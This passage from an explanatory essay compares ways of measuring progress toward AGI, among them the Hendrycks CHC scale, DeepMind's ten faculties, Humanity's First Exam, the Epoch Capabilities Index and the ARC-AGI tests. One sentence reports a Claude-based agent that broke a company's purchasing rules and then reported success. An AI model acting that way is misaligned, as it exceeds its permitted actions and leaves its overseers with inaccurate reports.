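GPT-5 already had all 12 points in 2025. Solving nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, or settling a famous open problem about fluids, would add no points for mathematics. The scale is therefore useless for tracking progress at the frontier of research. Its purpose is to measure whether a system can do what an educated person can do, and almost no educated people can do research mathematics.

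The 12 points are a minimum, because the same skills help with other tasks. In one memory task, the system must add 40 to the list [10, 20, 30] and then reverse the order, which is a beginner's programming exercise. A system that excels in all three subjects would probably also earn the points for short lists and sequences (two), deduction (two), planning (one), fast arithmetic (one) and reading comprehension (three). Those nine points would bring the total to 21.

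The total also depends on the weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as one reasonable choice among many. If coding had its own ten-point domain, the three subjects would be worth 22 points out of 110, or 20%. If science were also worth ten points instead of two, they would be worth 30 out of 118, or about 25%. Either way, about three-quarters or more of the scale would still cover other things.

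Hendrycks and colleagues exclude coding because of their definition of AGI as well as their use of CHC. They want to measure human-level ability rather than specialised, economically valuable skills, and many well-educated adults can't program. An evaluator who used OpenAI's definition, which refers to economically valuable work, would give far more weight to coding and very little to the ability to repeat a rhythm.

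The 12% figure measures how much of the scale the three subjects cover directly. It doesn't imply that a system with full marks in them is only 12% of the way to AGI, and an evaluator might still hope to predict the rest of the score from them. GPT-5 had all 12 points for mathematics and science and was a strong programmer, but it earned only 45 of the other 88 points. This is one model with one set of grades, but it shows that a system can get high marks in these subjects and still have large gaps elsewhere.

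### Why coding tests can miss a lack of memory

GPT-5's largest gap was in long-term memory storage, where it scored zero. In one test, a system reads a 3,000-word story, goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then answers questions about the plot in a new session. In another, a user tells the system how to sign off formal and informal emails, and a week later the evaluator checks whether it still does so without a reminder. The evaluators turn off external tools such as web search.

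Hendrycks and colleagues argue that strengths in other areas can hide this kind of weakness. A programmer can paste an entire project into a model's context window, the text it can consider at one time, so the model doesn't need to remember the project from the day before. Search tools can make up for a model's unreliable memory for facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say that long contexts take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

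Someone who cares only about what a system can do might reply that a workaround is fine if it works, since people also use diaries and calendars. The practical limit has also moved since 2025, and models now work for weeks on coding tasks such as those in MirrorCode. But success at long coding tasks is weaker evidence that a system can learn a colleague's preferences or get better at a job through experience, because the files of a coding project contain most of the record of earlier work, while these other kinds of learning leave much less of a record.

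A grader also has to decide which workarounds to allow. A model that can save notes between sessions might earn most of the ten points for memory storage, or none if the grader counts the notes as an external tool. That decision could change the total by nearly as much as mathematics and science together. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* lists memory conditions among the choices that CHC leaves to the evaluator, along with the weights and the treatment of images and sound.

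### DeepMind's ten faculties

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 also has ten parts, but it draws on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as intelligence tests. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own abilities and its monitoring of its own work. Executive functions include planning, switching between tasks and holding back habitual responses.

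Coding appears in more places here than on the Hendrycks scale. The full list includes understanding code under perception, writing it under generation, knowing about it under memory, and designing algorithms under problem solving. Mathematics appears under reasoning and problem solving. Scientific knowledge comes under memory, and devising new hypotheses and experiments comes under problem solving. But the list includes no specifically mathematical, scientific or programming ability under attention, metacognition, executive functions or social cognition.

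Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system in three stages:

1. Give it a wide range of private ("held-out") and independently checked tasks for each faculty.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults under the same conditions.
3. Work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty, and plot the ten results as a profile.

The paper doesn't reduce a system's profile to a single overall score. A system below the human median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks. One above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on each. Even a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would need further scrutiny, because no sample captures everything people can do. The paper's profiles are hypothetical, so they show how to read a result but don't measure any actual model.

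The human sample is the main improvement on the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, who set their pass marks using a mixture of exams, published human averages and judgment. Burnell and colleagues list Hendrycks and colleagues' work among proposals that lack robust comparisons with people. Testing a representative sample would also show how many adults fail the supposedly easy tasks.

Burnell and colleagues found too few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Two failures described earlier show why the first two matter. An agent based on Claude showed poor metacognition when it broke a company's purchasing rules and reported success without noticing its mistake. Models showed poor attention when irrelevant information led them to subtract five small kiwis they should have counted. Researchers found both weaknesses through tests of something else, so nobody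 knows how general they are.

To fill the gaps, Google ran a public contest with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, its data-science platform. Burnell and colleagues announced that entrants could design tests of the four neglected faculties or of executive functions, and try them on leading models. Entries were open from 17 March to 16 April 2026, and Google planned to announce the results on 1 June. A month is enough time to design a test and run it on a few models, but hardly enough to also give it to a representative sample of adults.

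### Questions that are easy for people

Factor analysis can find an ability only if people in the sample differ in it. If every adult can see how many mugs are on a table, scores on a mug-counting test won't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on other tests. A list of abilities based on differences between people can therefore miss things that nearly everyone can do, which may be difficult for a machine.

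*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of ability with 544 short questions. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill. The researchers kept an original only if at least three of four people had answered it correctly, usually in about a minute and without tools.

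The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. The standard score is the average proportion of correct answers, but they also wanted to measure how reliably a model answers correctly on repeated tries. If c of the six answers to a question are correct, the probability that four chosen at random are all correct is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4). A model with five correct answers out of six has a single-try score of 83%, but only 5/15, or 33%, on this measure. The score for a family of four questions is the product of their results, which is the probability that all 16 chosen answers are correct.

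The table shows the results as percentages for the top five models and for Claude Fable 5.2, which came ninth. The last two columns show the 16-answer score for particular subjects.

| Model | Single try | All 16 answers correct | Mathematics and algorithms | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 96.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 77.3 |
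| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 92.5 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 62.4 |

The top five models averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Each got at least one answer right in every family of questions, so they were rarely incapable of a whole type. When they failed in a family, it was usually because of a single question. But the failures were not all random, because about half of the shortfall across the 18 models came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts.

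These results are weaker evidence about how models compare with people than the name of the test suggests. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the top models' single-try scores on the whole set. Kelly and colleagues did not ask people the variants or repeat any questions, so there is no human figure for consistency. If people were equally accurate on the variants and their mistakes on different questions were unrelated, they would get all four questions in a family right about 68% of the time (0.908⁴), without any repeats. Real mistakes are probably more concentrated in certain families, which would raise that figure, but the 16-answer scores still don't show that people are more reliable than the best models.

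The test is better evidence of where models are weak. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of their wrong answers. Most often, they misjudged a position or direction in an image, or miscounted. Models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and algorithms. People, by contrast, were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and algorithms (76%). Only the order of the subjects is comparable, because people were tested on the larger set of candidate questions and the models' figures come from the smaller final set. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

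This is consistent with the positive correlations between models' scores, because a model that beats its rivals at mathematics may also beat them at vision even if all of them do worse at vision. But it means that an evaluator can't use a task's difficulty for humans to guess its difficulty for a model. More reasoning doesn't fix the problem. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its consistency fell by 42.4 points on mathematics and algorithms but by only 3.1 on vision.

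The researchers selected questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks. The test also covers only part of what the standard batteries leave out. Each question stands alone, so a model doesn't have to learn from experience, remember a previous conversation or work with anyone.

### Physical and social tasks

In 2023, Yujia Peng and colleagues in Beijing proposed the Tong test (from the Chinese term for "general"), which focuses on physical and social abilities. They argue that evaluators should test an AGI through continuing interaction with objects and people, and they propose doing so in a virtual world, which can generate unlimited tasks and requires only a simulated body. They want to see whether the system understands cause and effect, sets itself suitable tasks without instructions, and respects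 human values. The proposal has five levels of achievement.

Their case rests on the fact that written exams don't test whether a system can notice a problem by itself. A system taking an exam is told that there is a problem, what the problem is, and roughly what an answer should look like. An evaluator could instead place a small child near a hot pan in a kitchen and give the system no instructions. The system would have to notice the danger, work out what the child is about to do, and choose to act.

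The Hendrycks scale includes a few small items on social ability. Hendrycks and colleagues count recognising facial expressions as part of vision and predicting other people's reactions as part of common sense. They give two points to theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. In one sample question, a shopper picks up a sealed can of crisps with mould inside, and the system must say whether she is likely to know about the mould. A system could answer that correctly and still be bad at negotiating or at noticing that someone has lost interest. Burnell and colleagues include cooperation, negotiation and persuasion, which are closer to what the Tong test is for.

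The case for requiring a body depends on the definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues don't require one, and a person with severe paralysis can have general intelligence. A system without a robot or simulated body may still need to understand how objects move, but evaluators can partly test that understanding with images and video. The case for social tasks is stronger, because so much intellectual work involves other people.

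If a test includes human values, a capable system could fail it for lack of concern rather than lack of intelligence. It might fully understand that a child is in danger and do nothing. Burnell and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, and recommend testing both.

### Do human categories fit machines?

Critics of these frameworks can object that a machine need not divide its abilities the way people do. CHC is based on correlations between people's scores, and *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that these correlations don't identify a mechanism inside the test-taker. A score can describe what a system did on a test, but the claims that it measures an ability and that it predicts performance on other tasks each need separate evidence.

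Some of the borrowed tasks are poorer evidence about models than about people. A person must hold a spoken list of words in mind to repeat it in alphabetical order, so the task is a reasonable test of working memory. A language model can look back at the list in its prompt at any time, so the same score is poorer evidence of how it would cope with a task that people find hard because of their limited memory. Similarly, listing uses for a pencil in a minute tests how quickly a person can find ideas, but a model can produce text faster than anyone can speak.

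In people, skill at solving unfamiliar puzzles strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues say this may not hold for AI. They therefore give puzzle-solving no more weight than any other domain, to avoid assuming which abilities matter most in a machine. This addresses how the domains relate to each other, but not whether each task measures the same thing in a machine as in a person.

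Burnell and colleagues accept more of the objection. They think some aspects of human cognition probably won't matter for AI, and they note that AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as taking in text without seeing or hearing it. Their categories describe what a system achieves rather than how. For instance, they avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term stores because that division may be specific to the human brain. They say researchers still have to find out how a weakness in each faculty affects real work.

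The objection is therefore stronger against treating a score as a measurement of something inside the machine than against using human categories as a checklist. If AGI means the ability to do what people can do, the checklist has to cover what people can do, however the machine does it. And if abilities in machines are organised differently, evaluators have more reason to test each one separately. An adult who can do university mathematics can almost certainly count the keys on a ring and remember a conversation from the day before, so an examiner needn't check these abilities, but an evaluator has to check them in a model.

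## How should scores from different domains be combined?

An evaluator who tests each ability separately gets a list of scores. To judge whether the system is an AGI, the evaluator also needs a rule for combining them, and different rules can lead to opposite conclusions from the same scores.

### Averages and weak points

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 these scores out of ten in the domains they adapted from research on human intelligence.

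| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The arithmetic mean of GPT-5's ten scores is 57%, the total that Hendrycks and colleagues published. The geometric mean and the minimum are both 0, because one of the scores is 0. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so a single 0 makes it 0.

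These rules differ in whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. With the arithmetic mean, it always can, at a fixed rate, so an extra point in mathematics cancels a missing point in memory however little memory the system has. With the geometric mean, doubling one score cancels halving another, but nothing can cancel a zero. The minimum allows no compensation.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but point out that a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine whose worst component limits its power, and therefore recommend publishing the ten domain scores alongside the total.

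A system that scores zero in a domain failed every task in it but may still have some of the ability, and the geometric mean is zero in either case. If GPT-5 had earned a single point for memory storage, its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to 49%, while its arithmetic mean would have risen from 57% to 58%. A grader's decision about whether saved notes count as memory could therefore change the geometric mean more than years of progress in mathematics.

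### The generalised mean

Mathematicians have a single formula that covers all of these rules. For *n* scores between 0 and 1, the generalised mean is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

The exponent p controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. Setting p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p approaches minus infinity. The last column of the table shows the result if GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 3 and nothing else changed.

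| Rule | p | GPT-5 | With 3 points for memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 57% | 60% |
| Halfway rule | 0.5 | 49% | 57% |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0% | 49% |
| Minimum | Minus infinity | 0% | 30% |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain. It rejects the arithmetic mean because high scores in some domains can offset low scores in others, and the minimum because improving nine domains could leave the score unchanged. It averages the generalized mean M(p) over every p from −1 to 1 rather than choosing one exponent. By this measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

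A single zero would make the result 0 for every exponent of 0 or below, so the measure replaces each zero with one millionth, which raises GPT-5's geometric mean to about 16%. Testing GPT-5 cannot show which replacement value is right, yet the choice greatly affects the scores. The paper calls one millionth small enough not to affect them, but with 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39% and the coherence measure would be about 36%.

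As further support, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that these scores are closer to 24% than to 58%, the paper's figure for the arithmetic mean. This is weak evidence because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are on different scales, and the puzzle-writers could have produced almost any score by making the puzzles easier or harder.

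Evaluators face the same choice of rule when they combine scores within a domain. GPT-5's six points for auditory processing came from transcribing speech and speaking, while it got nothing for rhythm, musical judgment or distinguishing the sounds in words. It scored zero on at least one part of seven of the ten domains, so an evaluator who took the minimum within each domain would give it a zero in all seven. Anyone who insists that an AGI can have no serious gaps must therefore also decide how small an ability can be before lacking it no longer counts as a serious gap.

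### Requiring a pass on every test

A threshold rule sets a minimum score for each test and requires the system to reach all of them, as the Metaculus questions do. A high score on one test cannot make up for failing another, and scoring above a minimum earns no extra credit. The rule is easy to understand.

However, one badly made test can stop a system from passing, as errors in MMLU's answer key might on the stronger Metaculus question. Ho, Denain and colleagues note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that such errors can stop scores from ever reaching 100%. These faults are common enough to matter. In October 2026, Epoch AI announced that it had reviewed more benchmarks and graded three as flawed and one as verified. Four others had too little published information for a verdict.

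A system that has to pass every test may also fail by chance. Suppose a system has all the abilities measured by a battery of ten tests, but has a 5% chance of failing each test because of bad luck or a faulty question. If the failures are independent, it will pass all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If it needs only eight passes, as in the Marcus–Brundage bet, it will succeed about 99% of the time. But a system with no long-term memory and no hearing could also pass under this rule.

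Pass marks are usually arbitrary. If a system must score at least 90% on each of ten tests, one that scores exactly 90% on all of them passes, while one that scores 99% on nine and 89% on the tenth fails, although most people would prefer the second. A pass mark is easier to defend if it corresponds to something outside the test, such as the score below which a pilot's errors become dangerous, but nobody has found such a point for general intelligence.

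### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

An average or a threshold rule needs a score for every test in the battery, but evaluators rarely run every model on every test. Old models often have no results on new benchmarks, and few people run new models on saturated ones. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have had 6,802 scores, so more than 80% were missing.

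Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which according to Epoch AI's *Overview* combines 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the paper, but Epoch AI runs the index independently. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who took different exams. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

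score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. As C rises above D, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve towards 100%, rising quickly if α is large and gradually if it is small.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, an earlier set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above both. On ARC-AGI, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966, so the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−0.966)), or about 72%. The same calculation for WeirdML gives 59%. A model needs about 13 more points of capability to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML.

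Epoch AI knows only the scores, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together fit them best. If one model has scores on benchmarks A and B and another has scores on B and C, their scores on B show how the two models compare. That comparison also helps to show how hard A is relative to C, although neither model took both. With enough overlaps like this, the method places every model and benchmark on one scale without filling in missing scores.

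The links are weak if a model has few informative results, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. It publishes a 90% interval for nearly every model. Developers can still bias the index through the scores they choose to report, so Epoch AI also runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards.

The formula doesn't determine where zero is on the scale or how large a point is. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave each gap C − D, and therefore every predicted score, unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes would also leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues had used a different convention, which put GPT-5 at 2.65.

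Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. On the curves above, a model at that level should score about 91% on WeirdML and 99.8% on ARC-AGI. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives recent scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's score can shift when Epoch AI adds data, and by late October Fable 5.1 was at 166.

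### What one number leaves out

The index assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues accept isn't strictly true. Their results resemble the Claudiness pattern. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Still, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

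Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Fable 5.1 scored higher for software, at 167, despite its lower overall score. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as would be expected of a model with a general score of 160. These indexes can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics or at software, because the method makes both rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

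Like an arithmetic mean, the index lets strengths compensate for weaknesses, so a model that is unusually good at mathematics and unusually bad at vision can have the same score as a balanced one. If none of the 41 benchmarks tests an ability, lacking it completely does not lower a model's score.

The index also has no maximum. As capability rises, the expected score on any benchmark approaches 100% without reaching it, and Epoch AI can keep adding harder benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues chose their tasks to represent a well-educated adult, so 100% on their scale means AGI. No ECI score has a comparable meaning, and the formula gives a forecaster no reason to place the start of AGI at 180 rather than 170 or 200. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of the index's top two models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

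### Adding people to the scale

A single scale can't fit both people's and models' scores. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models have the opposite pattern. GPQA would have to be harder than ARC-AGI to fit the people's scores and easier to fit the models'. A forecaster therefore can't use such a scale to give a model's score meaning by saying that the model has passed the average person or a typical expert.

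In August 2026 researchers extended the index to deal with this problem. They gave each test-taker four abilities instead of one and included nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark can draw on the four abilities in different proportions. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

- Fluid intelligence, mainly abstract puzzles. The best models had probably passed average people but not experts.
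- Scientific knowledge and reasoning, including GPQA and FrontierMath. The best models had probably passed every human group, although these tests reward breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.
- Agentic capabilities, which long tasks such as software repairs require. The best models were about level with skilled generalists.
- Legacy question answering, mostly older tests that nobody had run on the newest models. The apparent human lead here says little about current systems.

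The same models were above human experts on some abilities and below them on others, which a single score would have hidden. The estimates are uncertain because only about 6% of the possible scores were available. With so little data, repeated runs of the analysis at first produced different sets of abilities, so the researchers had to add assumptions, including that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models still had lower fluid intelligence than average people.

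### Does capability have a unit?

A degree Celsius is the same amount of heating whether the water starts at 10 degrees or 50. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has a unit like this. Someone who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test probably knows more mathematics than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to conclude that they are 50% better at it.

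The ECI doesn't solve this problem, although Epoch AI describes a 10-point rise as equally impressive, in theory, from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. The size of each step depends on the S-shaped curve that the ECI uses to relate capability to benchmark scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, as does a rise from 50% to 73% or from 73% to 88%. Another curve might fit the scores just as well and space the models differently. If every benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the data would determine only the order of the models. IQ has the same limitation, since psychologists choose the scale so that scores follow a bell curve.

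This is a serious objection to claims about speed or distance, such as that progress has doubled or that a system is 57% of the way to AGI. It is a much weaker objection to rankings. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* itself reports a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI scores and their ranks, so in practice a different curve would probably not change the overall picture.

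Rescaling scores can change which system has the higher average across domains, even when it leaves every ranking within a domain unchanged. Suppose one system scores 50% in both mathematics and vision, and another scores 90% in mathematics and 20% in vision. The second has the higher mean, 55% against 50%. If capability were proportional to the square root of the score, the first would have the higher average, 0.71 against 0.70. Averaging square roots gives the same ranking as the generalised mean with p = 0.5. Choosing how far a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another is therefore closely related to choosing a unit of capability, and test scores alone can't settle either choice.

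Threshold rules avoid most of this difficulty because they depend only on whether a score reaches a cutoff, but someone still has to choose the cutoff.

### Profiles of human percentiles

Burnell and colleagues' profiles of ten human percentiles also depend only on rank order. A developer could use such a profile to see which faculty needs work, and an employer could check the faculties that a job requires. The ECI makes it much easier to compare two models or follow progress over several years, and it requires no human volunteers.

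Percentiles can't distinguish between systems that all beat everyone in the sample, as calculators would at arithmetic. Averaging percentiles also brings back the problem of units, because moving from the 98th to the 99th percentile may take as much improvement as moving from the 50th to the 60th.

An evaluator also needs a rule for turning a profile into a verdict. The obvious rule, requiring at least the human median on all ten faculties, would fail most people. If people's scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, which is near the usual figure for mental tests, only one person in 11 would reach the median on all ten. An evaluator could lower the required score on each faculty until most adults passed the whole test, or follow Morris and colleagues, who require the median of skilled adults on most tasks but not all. A system with no long-term memory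 would fail under the first approach if few adults had so little, but might pass under the second.

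## Can tests made of unfamiliar tasks settle the question?

Developers can prepare a model for coding, mathematics and science exams because they know roughly what the questions will look like. An evaluator can try to prevent this by setting tasks that neither the model nor its developers have seen before. If the model does well, it has probably learned something during the test.

The best-known attempt is ARC-AGI, a series of three tests from ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet started with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop. It follows Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, the tasks require only "core knowledge", which people have at birth or pick up very early with little teaching. An example is the idea that a hidden object still exists. The tasks use no language, so knowing a lot of facts should help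 little.

### Puzzles with coloured grids

In ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of grids of up to 30 by 30 coloured cells. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one task, the first grid contains green lines, some of which form closed loops, and in the second grid the inside of every loop is yellow. The test-taker must colour the inside of the loops in the new grid yellow and leave the open shapes unchanged. People take about 30 seconds on a typical task.

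Each task has its own rule, so memorising the answer to one doesn't help with another. In 2020 the winner of the first competition scored about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. The best competition score in 2024 was 53.5%, from a system that kept training during the test. Ordinary language models did poorly regardless of size. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with much more computing power.

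ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but made the rules more complicated, so that a typical task takes people about 300 seconds. In one task, a key at the top of the grid shows shapes with different numbers of holes, each in its own colour. The solver has to count the holes in each shape below and give it the matching colour. ARC Prize (2025) reported that language models without extended reasoning scored 0% at launch and that reasoning systems scored in single digits. At least two people had solved each task within two attempts.

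*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of that year's competition scored 24%. In December 2025 ARC Prize reported scores of 37.6% for the best commercial model and 54% for a system that repeatedly refined Gemini 3 Pro's answers. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%.

By then the format was no longer unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) suggests that developers had trained their models on similar puzzles, deliberately or not. Developers can have a model invent grid puzzles and try to solve them, check its answers with a program, and then train it on the reasoning that worked. Millions of such puzzles might cover most of the rules in the secret test set. As evidence, the foundation quotes reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI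 nor its colour codes. The model had almost certainly seen ARC-AGI material, but this doesn't show how much it had trained on similar puzzles or how much that training raised its score.

Specialised systems can also do well on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25% on the secret tasks. A model with only 76 million parameters, far too small to hold much other knowledge, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a hand-designed program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public tasks. A high score is therefore much better evidence of generality when the system wasn't built for the test.

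### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no explanation of the rules or the aim. One game, tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to move around to discover how they behave. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers wanted to test exploration and the choice of goals, which a puzzle with worked examples hardly requires. They also made the secret games different in kind from the 25 public ones, so that practice on those would help less.

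The score depends on how many actions a system needs the first time it meets a game. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, then

level score = (*h*/*a*)²,

with a small, capped bonus for beating the baseline. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Blind searching therefore scores badly. Later levels count for more, and the final score is an average over all the games. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, so a model can think for as long as it likes.

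The human baseline is higher than it may sound. Ten members of the public tried each game, and *h* is the median number of actions among only those who finished the level. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people finished every level of each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

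### What GPT-6 Astra scored

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, just over five months after the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores at six levels of reasoning effort on one of the secret sets, which has 55 games. The figures in brackets are the cost of each run, to the nearest thousand dollars.

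| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

In the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes, so its score of 62.7% measures how well it learns a game when it has to take notes before it is clear what will matter. Astra scored 99.9% with the provider adapter, which also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. That score measures how well Astra learns with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it.

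Neither figure is the percentage of games Astra won. A model could score about 63% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on some games and failing the others. With the adapter, the differences between levels of effort are too small to mean much, because one badly played game out of 55 could lower the score by up to 1.8 points.

In the adapter run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even after it could finish the games.

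Astra's notes suggest that it was working out how the games operate. In one game it wrote down its coordinates, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything. When researchers let it run code on tu93, it first wrote a program to navigate the maze, then added others for combat and patrols. It also wrote one to check its predictions against what happened. That is the kind of learning the test was meant to detect, although running code gave Astra tools that the human players did not have.

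Astra used actions efficiently but was expensive to run. Its best runs cost about $475 per game in the standard harness and $340 with the adapter. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each game solved.

### Should evaluators judge the model or the whole system?

OpenAI had raised this question before Astra's release. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth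 as much output. OpenAI argued that evaluators should use these settings because its customers use them.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses the same setup for every company's official scores to keep comparisons fair. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

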